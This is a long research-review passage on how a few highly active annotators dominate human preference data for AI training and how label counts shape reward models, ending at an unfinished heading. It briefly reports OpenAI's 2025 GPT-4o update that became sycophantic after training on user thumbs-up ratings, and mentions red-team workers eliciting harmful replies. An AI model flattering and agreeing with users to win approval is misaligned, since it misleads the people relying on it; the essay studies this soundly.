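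The choice of platform mattered far more than the screening. Someone who chose MTurk in 2019 for its attentive workers would have recruited very few people over 60 and far too many liberals. This imbalance could change a study's conclusions. In one experiment, participants gave their own view on abortion either before or after considering God's view. Considering God's view first increased opposition among the screened panel members by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. Among MTurk workers, fewer than half of whom were Christian, it made almost no difference (0.06 points).

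*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024) found the same tension in surveys of 13,053 people. Samples that used demographic quotas were closer to the public in both demographics and attitudes, but their respondents often gave poorer answers. Adding two attention checks near the start raised the average on the study's overall index of response quality from 0.771 to 0.822 without making the samples less representative. The gains were largest where quality had been lowest. Stricter filtering was riskier, especially on Lucid, the panel marketplace that also appeared in the browsing research.

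Professional respondents gave better answers than other participants in these surveys, and they were more common in the less representative samples. The second finding seems to conflict with the browsing histories, which showed widespread heavy survey taking on Lucid. Device type may explain the difference, since about 70% of Lucid participants in the nine-sample study used phones, while the Lucid browsing data came only from desktop users, who may take more surveys. Stagnaro and colleagues suspect that phones also account for some of the poorer answers, because people may be more distracted when using them.

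Cost encourages researchers to use platforms with attentive respondents. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* compared what platforms charged for each respondent who read the questions and answered meaningfully. Each such respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 through CloudResearch, $4.36 on MTurk and $8.17 through Qualtrics. An AI developer who judged platforms by this figure alone would have little reason to pay for people the cheaper platforms miss.

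## What developers disclose about their annotators

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how their annotators divided the work, and in each case a small minority did at least half of it. The figures date from 2021 and 2022, and the companies have long since replaced the models they trained on that data. These figures are good evidence of how a few early datasets were made, but they don't show who labels data for these companies now.

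### The papers of 2021 and 2022

OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to search the web and answer questions with references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that 56 people supplied the data. Ten from the freelance site Upwork supplied about a quarter of it, and 46 from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the rest. The five most productive people supplied about half of all the data.

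The data consisted of 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations, in which a person answered a question using the browser so that the model could imitate them. Across both kinds of data combined, the top five contributors each produced about 10% on average, and the other 51 about 1% each. A comparison took about ten minutes and a demonstration about 15, so the whole dataset represents roughly 5,100 hours of work. If the top five did half of the comparisons and half of the demonstrations, they averaged more than 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work.

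Even the headcount of 56 probably overstates how many people worked regularly. Nakano and colleagues sent a satisfaction survey to everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, which left out people who quit during the paid trial or soon afterwards. Three rounds of the survey drew 41 responses in total, so unless many people ignored it, only about 14 qualified for a typical round.

Anthropic reported a more extreme split. To train an early assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues invited US workers with MTurk's Masters status to talk to language models and choose the better of two responses at each turn (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). When the company decided which workers to keep, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. That share may have changed before the project reached its final total of about 162,000 comparisons.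 Bai and colleagues also write that MTurk, rather than Upwork, supplied about 80% of their datasets, which is a separate figure from the 20 workers' share.

Anthropic published more detail about its red team, the people it paid to provoke models into harmful replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 workers made 38,961 attacks, and that all but 17 of them came from MTurk. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker picked the more harmful of two responses at each turn. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, on average more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for the other workers.

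Ganguli and colleagues also plotted the full contribution curve. The 80% figure alone implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.65, close to the minimum of about 0.67 implied by TurkPrime's records of research studies on MTurk. Only 115 of the 324 workers completed a demographic survey, and the researchers could not link the anonymous answers to the attacks, so we don't know whether the 50 most active workers differed from the rest even in age or education. Anthropic also used red-team comparisons to train its helpful and harmless assistant, so the company's two figures describe overlapping data.

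OpenAI disclosed less about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that the company used a screening test to choose about 40 people from Upwork and Scale AI, another data-labelling company. They did not report how much of the labelling each person did. Most comparisons had only one annotator, so there was usually no second opinion to compare with a very active person's choice.

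Some research teams used even fewer people. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all of them used crowd workers for training or evaluation, but at least 13 also relied on their own authors for tasks such as writing principles or example prompts. In one paper, two authors supplied the feedback data and two others evaluated the results.

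### How developers ended up with small groups

The most active people on survey platforms largely select themselves by finding more tasks and taking them faster. AI developers also decide which annotators to keep, and this can make a temporary imbalance permanent.

At Anthropic, the Masters requirement had already limited who could join, and about 20 of those who did worked far more than the rest. Bai and colleagues then reviewed only the most prolific workers, judging them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They banned a small number of people for very poor work and kept a "select" group for the rest of the project. The company corresponded with this group by email and in a shared chat channel, where workers could raise problems and discuss pay. Someone with excellent judgment who had done only a few tasks would have had little chance of joining this group.

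The 80% figure therefore describes a concentration that workers' own activity produced before Anthropic chose anyone from the pool. The company then built its regular workforce from the same people.

Anthropic's review assessed workers on their writing rather than on their choices between responses. Bai and colleagues assumed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better at recognising a good response. When they checked later, their workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. The disagreement could reflect carelessness, real differences in taste or pairs of responses too similar in quality to rank reliably. The workers also often preferred responses with broken web links, although the company had told them to reward honesty.

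OpenAI tested its annotators' judgment more directly for WebGPT. Its researchers completed about 100 comparisons, gave the same ones to every annotator and monitored how often the answers matched. The final agreement rate was 74%, which isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's rate because the task and scoring differed.

WebGPT also shows that concentration can occur without pay per task. OpenAI paid by the hour, so annotators could earn more by working longer but not by rushing. The work was demanding because they had to assess an answer's references and how well those references supported its claims. Most annotators had at least an undergraduate degree, and all had gone through a paid trial. A developer that has invested that much in an annotator has good reason to keep giving them work.

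The red team's work was closer to ordinary crowd work. Anthropic paid MTurk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and workers could do more than one set. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term beginning with a given letter for a given target, changing the letter and the target each time. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible. One person could therefore submit a large number of attacks with little variety among them.

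The research on professional respondents is therefore more relevant to Anthropic's MTurk workers than to the people who spent months on WebGPT. Even on MTurk, nobody has shown that the people who did the most labelling were also the busiest survey takers.

### Datasets built for breadth

Other projects set out to collect feedback from many more people. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, attracted more than 13,500 contributors, who wrote 161,443 messages and gave 461,292 quality ratings, according to Köpf and colleagues (2023) in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. That is an average of about 12 messages and 34 ratings each, but individual contributions varied widely. Köpf and colleagues warned that more engaged users had contributed more annotations, so the dataset overrepresented their values and interests.

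Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and asked each to have six conversations with AI models and rate the responses. Some people did fewer, and some probably did more, because they lost count, misunderstood the instructions or had technical problems. Together they had 8,011 conversations, an average of 5.3 per person. If nobody had gone over six, the most active 10% could have had no more than about 11% of the conversations. The researchers also released a balanced subset that corrects for any extra conversations.

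PRISM set a quota for conversations but not for the ratings within them. A conversation could last two to ten turns, so a participant who always used all ten would rate five times as many turns as one who always stopped at two. The gap was much larger in the red team, where the most active workers averaged about 22 times as many attacks as the rest.

Outside the UK and the US, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues ran 33 separate country studies so that participants from the countries with the most active Prolific workforces would not fill most of the places. This helped balance the countries, but within each one, the places may still have gone to the people who checked Prolific most often.

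*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers hired the annotators through a data-labelling company at $28 to $90 an hour and told them to follow their own preferences instead of guessing what the company wanted. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons.

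The busiest annotator completed 249 conversations. Each conversation had at most four turns, so this person made at most 996 comparisons, about 0.4% of the total. Zhang, Milli and colleagues published a chart of conversations per person with a long tail of very active annotators, but they did not calculate the share that the most active annotators contributed. The average number of comparisons, about 65, is slightly below the median. This suggests that the tail is modest, because a few people with very large totals would pull the average well above the median.

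Meta also screened its annotators, removing more than 350 who failed several quality or performance checks. Everyone needed some English because the instructions were in English. When the labelling company failed to deliver the mix of people Meta had asked for, Meta responded with a second round of recruitment and then selected balanced subsets for the five countries, with 2,215 people in total. These subsets balance the number of people from each age, gender and ethnic group, but not the number of comparisons they made. If older annotators did less work than younger ones, their comparisons would still be underrepresented.

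HUMAINE had more participants than any of these, but it was meant to rank finished models, not train them. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, where all three work. Participants talked with two models at once and compared them on five qualities. They could take part once for each demographic group they belonged to, and again when a new batch opened.

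Those rules allowed repeat participation, but there seems to have been very little. The dataset contains 119,890 judgments, or 23,978 comparisons at five judgments each, which is only 574 more than the number of participants. Unless the participant count includes some people more than once, nearly everyone contributed a single comparison.

| Dataset | People | Amount of data | Limit per person | How the work was divided |
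|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations | None stated | Top 5 supplied about 50% |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | Unclear | About 162,000 comparisons | None stated | About 20 people supplied about 80% when Anthropic chose whom to keep |
| Anthropic red team | 324 | 38,961 attacks | None stated | About 50 people made about 80%; full curve published |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | About 33,000 prompts with ranked responses | None stated | Not reported |
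| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | 161,443 messages and 461,292 ratings | None stated | Uneven, according to its creators |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 rated turns | Six conversations | Median of 19 rated turns |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | None stated | Median of 67 comparisons; maximum of 249 conversations; chart published |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | About 23,978 comparisons | One per demographic group in each batch | About one comparison each |

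A wide range of annotators can still record a narrow range of preferences if the responses they choose between are too similar. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated sets of four responses from each of 21 models, only 15% of the sets on average included one expressing traditional values, so someone who wanted such an answer usually could not have chosen it. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset covering several countries, cites this research as evidence that PRISM lacks diversity of values and also criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries. The lack of diverse values comes mainly from the responses and would remain even if PRISM had recruited a perfectly representative sample of the world's population.

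### Where feedback comes from now

Developers now draw on paid specialists, crowd workers, ordinary users, other AI models and automatic checks. They have not made the mix public for any leading model.

Lambert describes how developers buy comparisons from data-labelling companies. The two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the annotators' work then arrives in weekly batches, often over about six weeks. A contract of around $500,000 counts as small. Buyers have to book annotators weeks in advance for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding, because supply is limited. That scarcity could mean that a few specialists do much of the work in a subject, but the companies don't publish figures that would show whether they do.

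Prolific now offers developers a pre-qualified group that it calls "AI taskers". In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 424 of them to answer difficult questions and spot deceptive behaviour by AI systems. They describe the group as experienced in testing, evaluating and aligning models. The work was spread evenly, with participants answering an average of 18 questions each and a standard deviation of only five. A developer can therefore recruit very experienced people without any of them dominating a dataset, if it fixes the amount of work per person. The study was research on human oversight and doesn't show how much training data comes from this pool.

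Public leaderboards are another source of feedback. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Petrova and colleagues point out that the voters are anonymous and choose to take part, so nobody knows how well they represent other users. Developers receive some of the data, and Singh and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. A company could use it to train models, to decide which version of a model to release, or both.

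Chatbot companies also collect preferences inside their own products, by showing users two responses side by side or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that some developers train on these choices directly and others use them only to compare models. The image generator Midjourney shows users several pictures and trains on the ones they select.

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of user ratings after an update to GPT-4o went wrong. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model sycophantic, or too quick to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting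 sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

This episode shows that ordinary users' feedback can affect a widely used model. It is weak evidence about the influence of highly active participants, because OpenAI did not report how many people gave ratings or how many ratings each person gave. If most users reward flattery, giving everyone equal weight would not have prevented the problem.

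User ratings could still be very concentrated, because people who talk to a chatbot more have more chances to rate it, much as frequent survey takers fill a disproportionate share of the places in a study. The concentration also depends on who chooses to leave ratings, and people with strong opinions may do so more often.

AI models now make many comparisons themselves. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and an AI model uses them to judge which response is better. Influence then lies mostly with the people who write the principles and with whatever shaped the judging model, which may itself have learned from human comparisons. Counting comparisons per annotator therefore reveals little about who has influence. People can still be involved in other parts of the training. Kirk, Bean and colleagues list the constitutional AI paper among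 those that used crowd workers from Surge AI.

For some tasks, a computer program can check the answer, so nobody needs to state a preference. In mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and treat the correct one as preferred. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter G. The developer prompts a model with and without the rule about the letter G, then treats the poem that follows it as preferred. This works much less well for tone, tact or political balance, where people's tastes differ most.

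### What remains undisclosed

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Even if the human share is small, annotators could still have substantial influence, because a company could use their comparisons to train or test the AI judges that produce the rest of the data.

According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with all its human preference data and a full account of how the developer collected it. By default, labelling contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data. Many new teams avoid collecting human data by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model. A team that reuses a reward model takes on the preferences of the people who labelled its training data, often without knowing who they were.

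Even a company's purchase records would not show whose preferences reached the final model. Lambert expects developers to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and thinks they probably spend millions of dollars on data they never use. If the discarded work comes mostly from people who tried the task briefly and left, the training data will be more concentrated than the data the company bought. Limiting the number of comparisons used from each person would make it less concentrated.

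PRISM and Community Alignment show which comparisons came from the same person, so anyone can calculate what share of the data came from the most active annotators, or give each annotator equal weight. Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons lack this information, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own rough figures.

Even a simple count of annotators can be wrong. Zhang, Milli and colleagues list 115 annotators for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, but the red-teaming part alone involved 324 people. Exactly 115 red-team members completed the demographic survey, so someone may have mistaken the number of survey respondents for the size of the whole workforce.

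Developers could fill much of this gap by publishing how many people's comparisons they used in the final training run and what share came from the most active 10% of those people. They wouldn't have to release any comparisons or identify anyone. Data-labelling companies already need records of who did what in order to pay people, so the numbers should be fairly easy to produce for purchased data.

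## How label counts become weight in a reward model

A small group's share of the labels affects the finished system in two stages, first through the reward model's scores and then through the training that favours high-scoring responses. This training can make the system almost certain to produce a response that scores only modestly higher than the alternatives.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator picks A is

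P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If the choices are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(r(wᵢⱼ) − r(lᵢⱼ))

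Here i runs over the annotators, j runs over the nᵢ comparisons annotator i made, w is the response they chose, and l is the one they rejected. An annotator with 720 comparisons contributes 720 terms, and one with 20 contributes 20. The score r does not depend on i, so ordinary training does not use the annotator's identity.

Theoretical work usually leaves out this inequality. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses the same double sum but gives every user an equal number of comparisons to simplify the exposition. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard assumption that each label is a random draw from the population's preferences. When a few people supply most of the labels, a randomly chosen label usually comes from one of them, so it doesn't represent a random member of the population.

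### One hundred annotators and two kinds of answer

Suppose 100 annotators choose between concise and detailed answers. Ten of them label 720 pairs each and the other 90 label 20 each, so the ten supply 7,200 of the 9,000 labels, or 80%. The ten pick the concise answer 70% of the time, and the other 90 pick it 40% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that the reward model gives every concise answer one score and every detailed answer another, so it only has to learn the difference, d, between the two scores.

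The concise answer wins 5,040 labels from the ten and 720 from the rest, which makes 5,760 of 9,000, or 64%. Calculus gives the best-fitting gap. A small increase in d raises the log-likelihood by 1 − σ(d) for each label that favours the concise answer and lowers it by σ(d) for each label that favours the detailed one. These effects cancel when

5,760 − 9,000 × σ(d) = 0

so σ(d) = 0.64 and d = ln(0.64 / 0.36) = +0.58. The fitted model reproduces the share of labels, whoever they came from.

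In the same calculation, when d is zero, the ten busy annotators pull it up with a total force of 1,440, and the other 90 pull it down with a total force of 180. As d rises, the ten pull less, because the model already predicts more of their choices, and the 90 pull more. The forces balance when each group pulls with a total of 432, and each busy annotator is then still pulling nine times as hard as each of the others.

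The developer can count people equally by dividing each annotator's terms by nᵢ. The fit then reproduces the average of the 100 people's rates, (10 × 70% + 90 × 40%) / 100 = 43%. The gap becomes ln(0.43 / 0.57) = −0.28, so the reward model now scores the detailed answer higher.

### From a small gap to near-certainty

A gap of 0.58 is modest. It becomes decisive in the next stage, when the developer trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. The usual objective, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, is to maximise

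expected reward − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving. (Most papers call the penalty β.) The best solution multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two responses this means

new odds = old odds × e^(d/λ)

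If the starting model gives each kind of answer half the time and λ is 0.1, the pooled reward gap multiplies the odds of a concise answer by e^5.75, or about 315, so the trained model gives the concise answer 99.7% of the time. If each person had equal weight, the odds would be nearly 17 to 1 against the concise answer.

| | Labels favouring the concise answer | Reward gap | Concise answers after training |
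|---|---|---|---|
| All labels pooled | 64% | +0.58 | 99.7% |
| No more than 100 labels per person | 51% | +0.03 | 57% |
| Each person counted equally | 43% | −0.28 | 6% |

The middle row shows that a cap can be too loose to restore the majority view. In this example, any cap above 90 labels per person still leaves the concise answer ahead, although most annotators usually prefer the detailed one. A cap of 20 would count everyone equally but discard 7,000 of the 9,000 labels, while reweighting keeps them all.

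Training exaggerates any lead one response has over another, even if the labels are balanced between people. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine a reward model that accurately records a 51% to 49% split. With no penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model gives the majority's response every time. They call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and propose a different penalty that makes the response probabilities match the preferences in the reward model. In the worked example, their method would yield the concise answer 64% of the time instead of 99.7%, though that figure would still reflect the number of labels rather than the number of people.

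Because of this exaggeration, unequal counts matter most when they move a preference across 50%. If counting people equally had given 60% instead of 43%, the trained model would have produced the concise answer 98.3% of the time, and few users would notice the difference from 99.7%.

### The effective number of annotators

The ten busy annotators in the example have different tastes from the rest. Suppose instead that people's tastes vary but have nothing to do with how much they label. Write pᵢ for the rate at which annotator i picks the concise answer, and let these rates vary around an average μ with a standard deviation of s. The pooled share is then a weighted average of the pᵢ, with weights proportional to nᵢ. Its expected value is μ, however unequal the counts. Its variance is the same as for a simple average over a smaller group of equally active people, whose size is

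effective number = (Σ nᵢ)² / Σ nᵢ²

In the example this is 9,000² / (10 × 720² + 90 × 20²), or about 15.5. The dataset has 100 annotators but is about as informative on the average person's taste as one with 15 or 16 annotators who did equal work.

If s is 0.2, the standard error of the pooled share is 0.2 / √15.5 = 0.051, compared with 0.2 / √100 = 0.020 under equal weights. Chance variation in individual labels adds little to either figure. If the true average is 43%, the pooled share has a roughly 9% chance of exceeding 50%, in which case training would push the model most of the way to the wrong answer. With equal weights, that chance is below 0.1%.

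Collecting more labels from the same busy people concentrates influence further. If the ten doubled their output to 1,440 labels each, the effective number of people would fall to 12.6. In the original example, if one of the ten changed their rate from 70% to 30%, the pooled result would move by 3.2 points, compared with 0.09 points for an equal change by one of the other 90. OpenAI's published shares for WebGPT imply an effective number of at most about 18 out of 56 people.

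### Pooling people who disagree

Giving everyone equal weight doesn't settle how to combine conflicting tastes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't available to the reward model as an input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that ordinary reward learning, if it has unlimited data and can assign any score to each response, ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that it beats another response.

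The proof extends the balancing condition in the worked example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. Because win rates are averages over labels, when people do unequal amounts of work the result is a Borda election in which some voters cast 36 times as many ballots as others.

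Borda count ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This harms poorer students far more than it benefits the others. The same could happen if only half the users had high incomes but that half supplied 80% of the labels.

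The rule can also favour a response that nobody strongly prefers. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user. The first strongly prefers long summaries, the second strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Average satisfaction is higher with long or short summaries, but medium ones have the highest Borda count because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others. A change in who does the labelling can reverse such a small lead. If the people who prefer long summaries did twice as much labelling as each of the other groups, long summaries would beat medium ones in 61% of their comparisons.

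The choice of which responses to show people can also affect how the responses rank. In another of their examples, which has three responses, raising one response's frequency in the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. Neither more data nor equal numbers of labels per person would fix this.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the response with the highest average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons. An even split might come from people who don't care or from two camps that care a great deal. It helps to know which labels came from the same person, because a developer can learn something about how much people differ from two answers by one person. Shirali and colleagues use this to derive a correction to Direct Preference Optimization that needs only pairs of comparisons by the same user. Developers who discard annotator identities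 can neither apply this correction nor reweight the labels.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much anonymity can reduce average satisfaction. Their "distortion" is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the trained model achieves in the worst case. Suppose people are so consistent that they choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average, reaches this limit. When people are very consistent, the worst-case distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as high, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model can raise it much further. These results describe the worst possible populations, and typical losses may be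 small. But they hold even when everyone contributes equally, so equalising label counts removes only one source of error.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) take one comparison from each user by design and let the system respond differently to different groups. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, turning each person's ratings into one simulated comparison. For the worst-served group, the best single choice of coffees was 1.08 times as satisfying as what their method served, and 1.28 times as satisfying as what Nash learning served.

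#### Picking an annotator at random

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between two responses with the probabilities in the fitted reward model, before further training exaggerates them. On average, its effect on people is the same as if it answered each question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. Each annotator's chance of being picked is their share of the labels on that question. In the worked example, the system would copy one of the ten busy annotators 80% of the time.

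The result requires that people's preferences be a weighted sum of fixed features of the responses, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the annotators judged. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of Borda count. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that nobody can gain this way in their setting if annotators always pick the response they like better, because a false answer only spoils the cases in which the system copies that person. But their proof takes each person's share of the labels as fixed, and an annotator who chooses how much to work can still gain influence by labelling more.

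### What the two-answer model leaves out

Instructions can narrow the differences between people. If the developer tells everyone to prefer concise answers, the ten might choose them 90% of the time and the rest 85%. Pooling the labels would give 89% and weighting people equally would give 85.5%, and training would produce almost the same model from either. Unequal counts can therefore matter most where the instructions are vague or don't cover the case.

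Instructions can also create hidden context. Annotators for Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them with prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. People who do most of their work under one instruction will push the combined model toward that instruction's criterion, even if they have the same values as everyone else.

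The example also assumes that all the annotators judge the same kinds of prompt. Suppose the ten busy people judged only coding questions and the other 90 judged everything else. The reward model could learn to favour concise code but detailed explanations on other subjects. The ten would then have all the direct weight on coding questions, rather than the overall 80%, and none on the rest. Where annotators write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic, the wording and subject may partly indicate who is judging. The model could then learn to apply one person's taste mainly to prompts like the ones that person writes.

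A real reward model is a neural network, and Halpern and colleagues point out that it has to generalise from the sampled prompts, responses and annotators to new ones. A preference learned from one person's 720 comparisons might affect its scores on every subject, or only on the topics that person worked on. The two-answer model cannot show which will happen.

Generalisation also breaks some guarantees that hold when each response has its own score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This can happen because the model is fitted to all comparisons at once, so many comparisons that favour some features can outweigh a unanimous preference elsewhere. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender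 and Kraiczy have found a way to reweight the comparisons so that the model respects this kind of unanimity. Their method differs from giving each annotator equal weight, which is also called reweighting.

Finally, the formula for the trained model assumes training reaches the best possible solution. Developers often stop earlier, which would leave the model somewhere between its starting behaviour and the 99.7% in the table.

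### When unequal weight is a fault

The worked example shows that label counts can reverse a result, but it doesn't show that 43% is the right answer. Coyne describes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority. These roles lead to different conclusions about the same 9,000 labels, and he argues that developers rarely say which role they have in mind.

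If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the right label is the one the designers would have chosen. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened annotators partly on agreement with them. If OpenAI wanted concise answers, the ten busy annotators would be closer to the target than the other 90, and equal weighting would make the model worse. Coyne also thinks designers have a good claim to settle matters of style, which would include answer length. Concentration is still a risk, because a busy annotator who misreads the rulebook repeats the error hundreds of times. The remedy is to check the busiest annotators' work against the designers' own choices.

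When labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, rather than about what a community thinks, an accurate annotator should have more influence than a careless one, and equal weight per person has no special merit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's part of the training loss by a reliability score. If that part is a sum over the person's labels, though, a reliable annotator with 720 labels still has 36 times the weight of an equally reliable one with 20. Drawing on more independent people can also make the combined judgment more accurate. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 15 people is right about 79% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98%.

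Coyne classes Anthropic's early assistant as an evidence project because the company let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". When about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, that crowd was small, with an effective number of at most 31 workers, however many others had taken part.

Unequal weight is plainly a fault when the aim is to find out what a community thinks, as it would be in a poll. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree and less to controversial ones. This makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, but in an estimate of public opinion it would play down the questions on which the public is divided. Carelessness is a separate problem, which Liu and colleagues model as coin-flipping. If half the labels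 from the 90 occasional annotators were coin flips, their measured preference for the concise answer would rise from 40% to 45%, and equal weighting would not correct the error.

The authority role sets the strictest standard. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature, whose decisions bind the developer because of who its members are, whether or not the decisions are correct. He recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a side. A legislature in which ten of the 100 members held 80% of the votes because they had worked the longest hours would have little claim to obedience. Coyne argues that annotators gain authority only as a random or representative group, and only if the developer agrees to be bound by them. People who signed up on a crowd work platform for pay don't meet the first condition, even if they all label the same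 number of pairs.

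## Tests on trained models and reweighted data

Unequal label counts can distort a model only if training passes on labellers' habits. There is good evidence that it does, but most of it concerns which groups took part, and very little concerns how much work each person did.

### Models that learned their annotators' habits

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which predates modern chatbots, studied three datasets that crowd workers had written to train and test language models. Five of the 132 annotators wrote about 70% of CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and five of 84 wrote about 53% of OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science. The five most prolific of 380 annotators wrote 22% of MNLI, a much larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

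The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on each dataset. Including the writer's identity with each question raised the model's accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, though the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. BERT could also learn to recognise the busiest CommonsenseQA writers from their questions alone.

The model often did badly on questions by writers whose work was not in its training data. For OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues held out five groups of occasional writers, one group at a time. Accuracy on their questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on an equally large random set of questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

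They also held out each of the five most productive writers in turn, which comes close to testing what happens without them. On OpenBookQA, the model did 13.5 points worse on one writer's questions and 8.2 points better on another's. For the person who wrote 24% of the dataset, the difference was only 0.9 points.

Some people write easier questions, which could hide the effect of an unfamiliar style. To separate difficulty from style, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of the held-out person's questions into the training data and removed the same number of other questions. On the two smaller datasets, accuracy on that person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had been missing something specific to the writer. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more robust there because MNLI is larger and its work was divided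 more evenly.

A person's style shows much more in a written question than in a choice between two chatbot responses, so these effects are probably larger than they would be in comparison data. The researchers also tested each model on the absent writer's questions. They did not test whether removing a prolific writer made the model better or worse for everyone else.

### Opinions before and after feedback training

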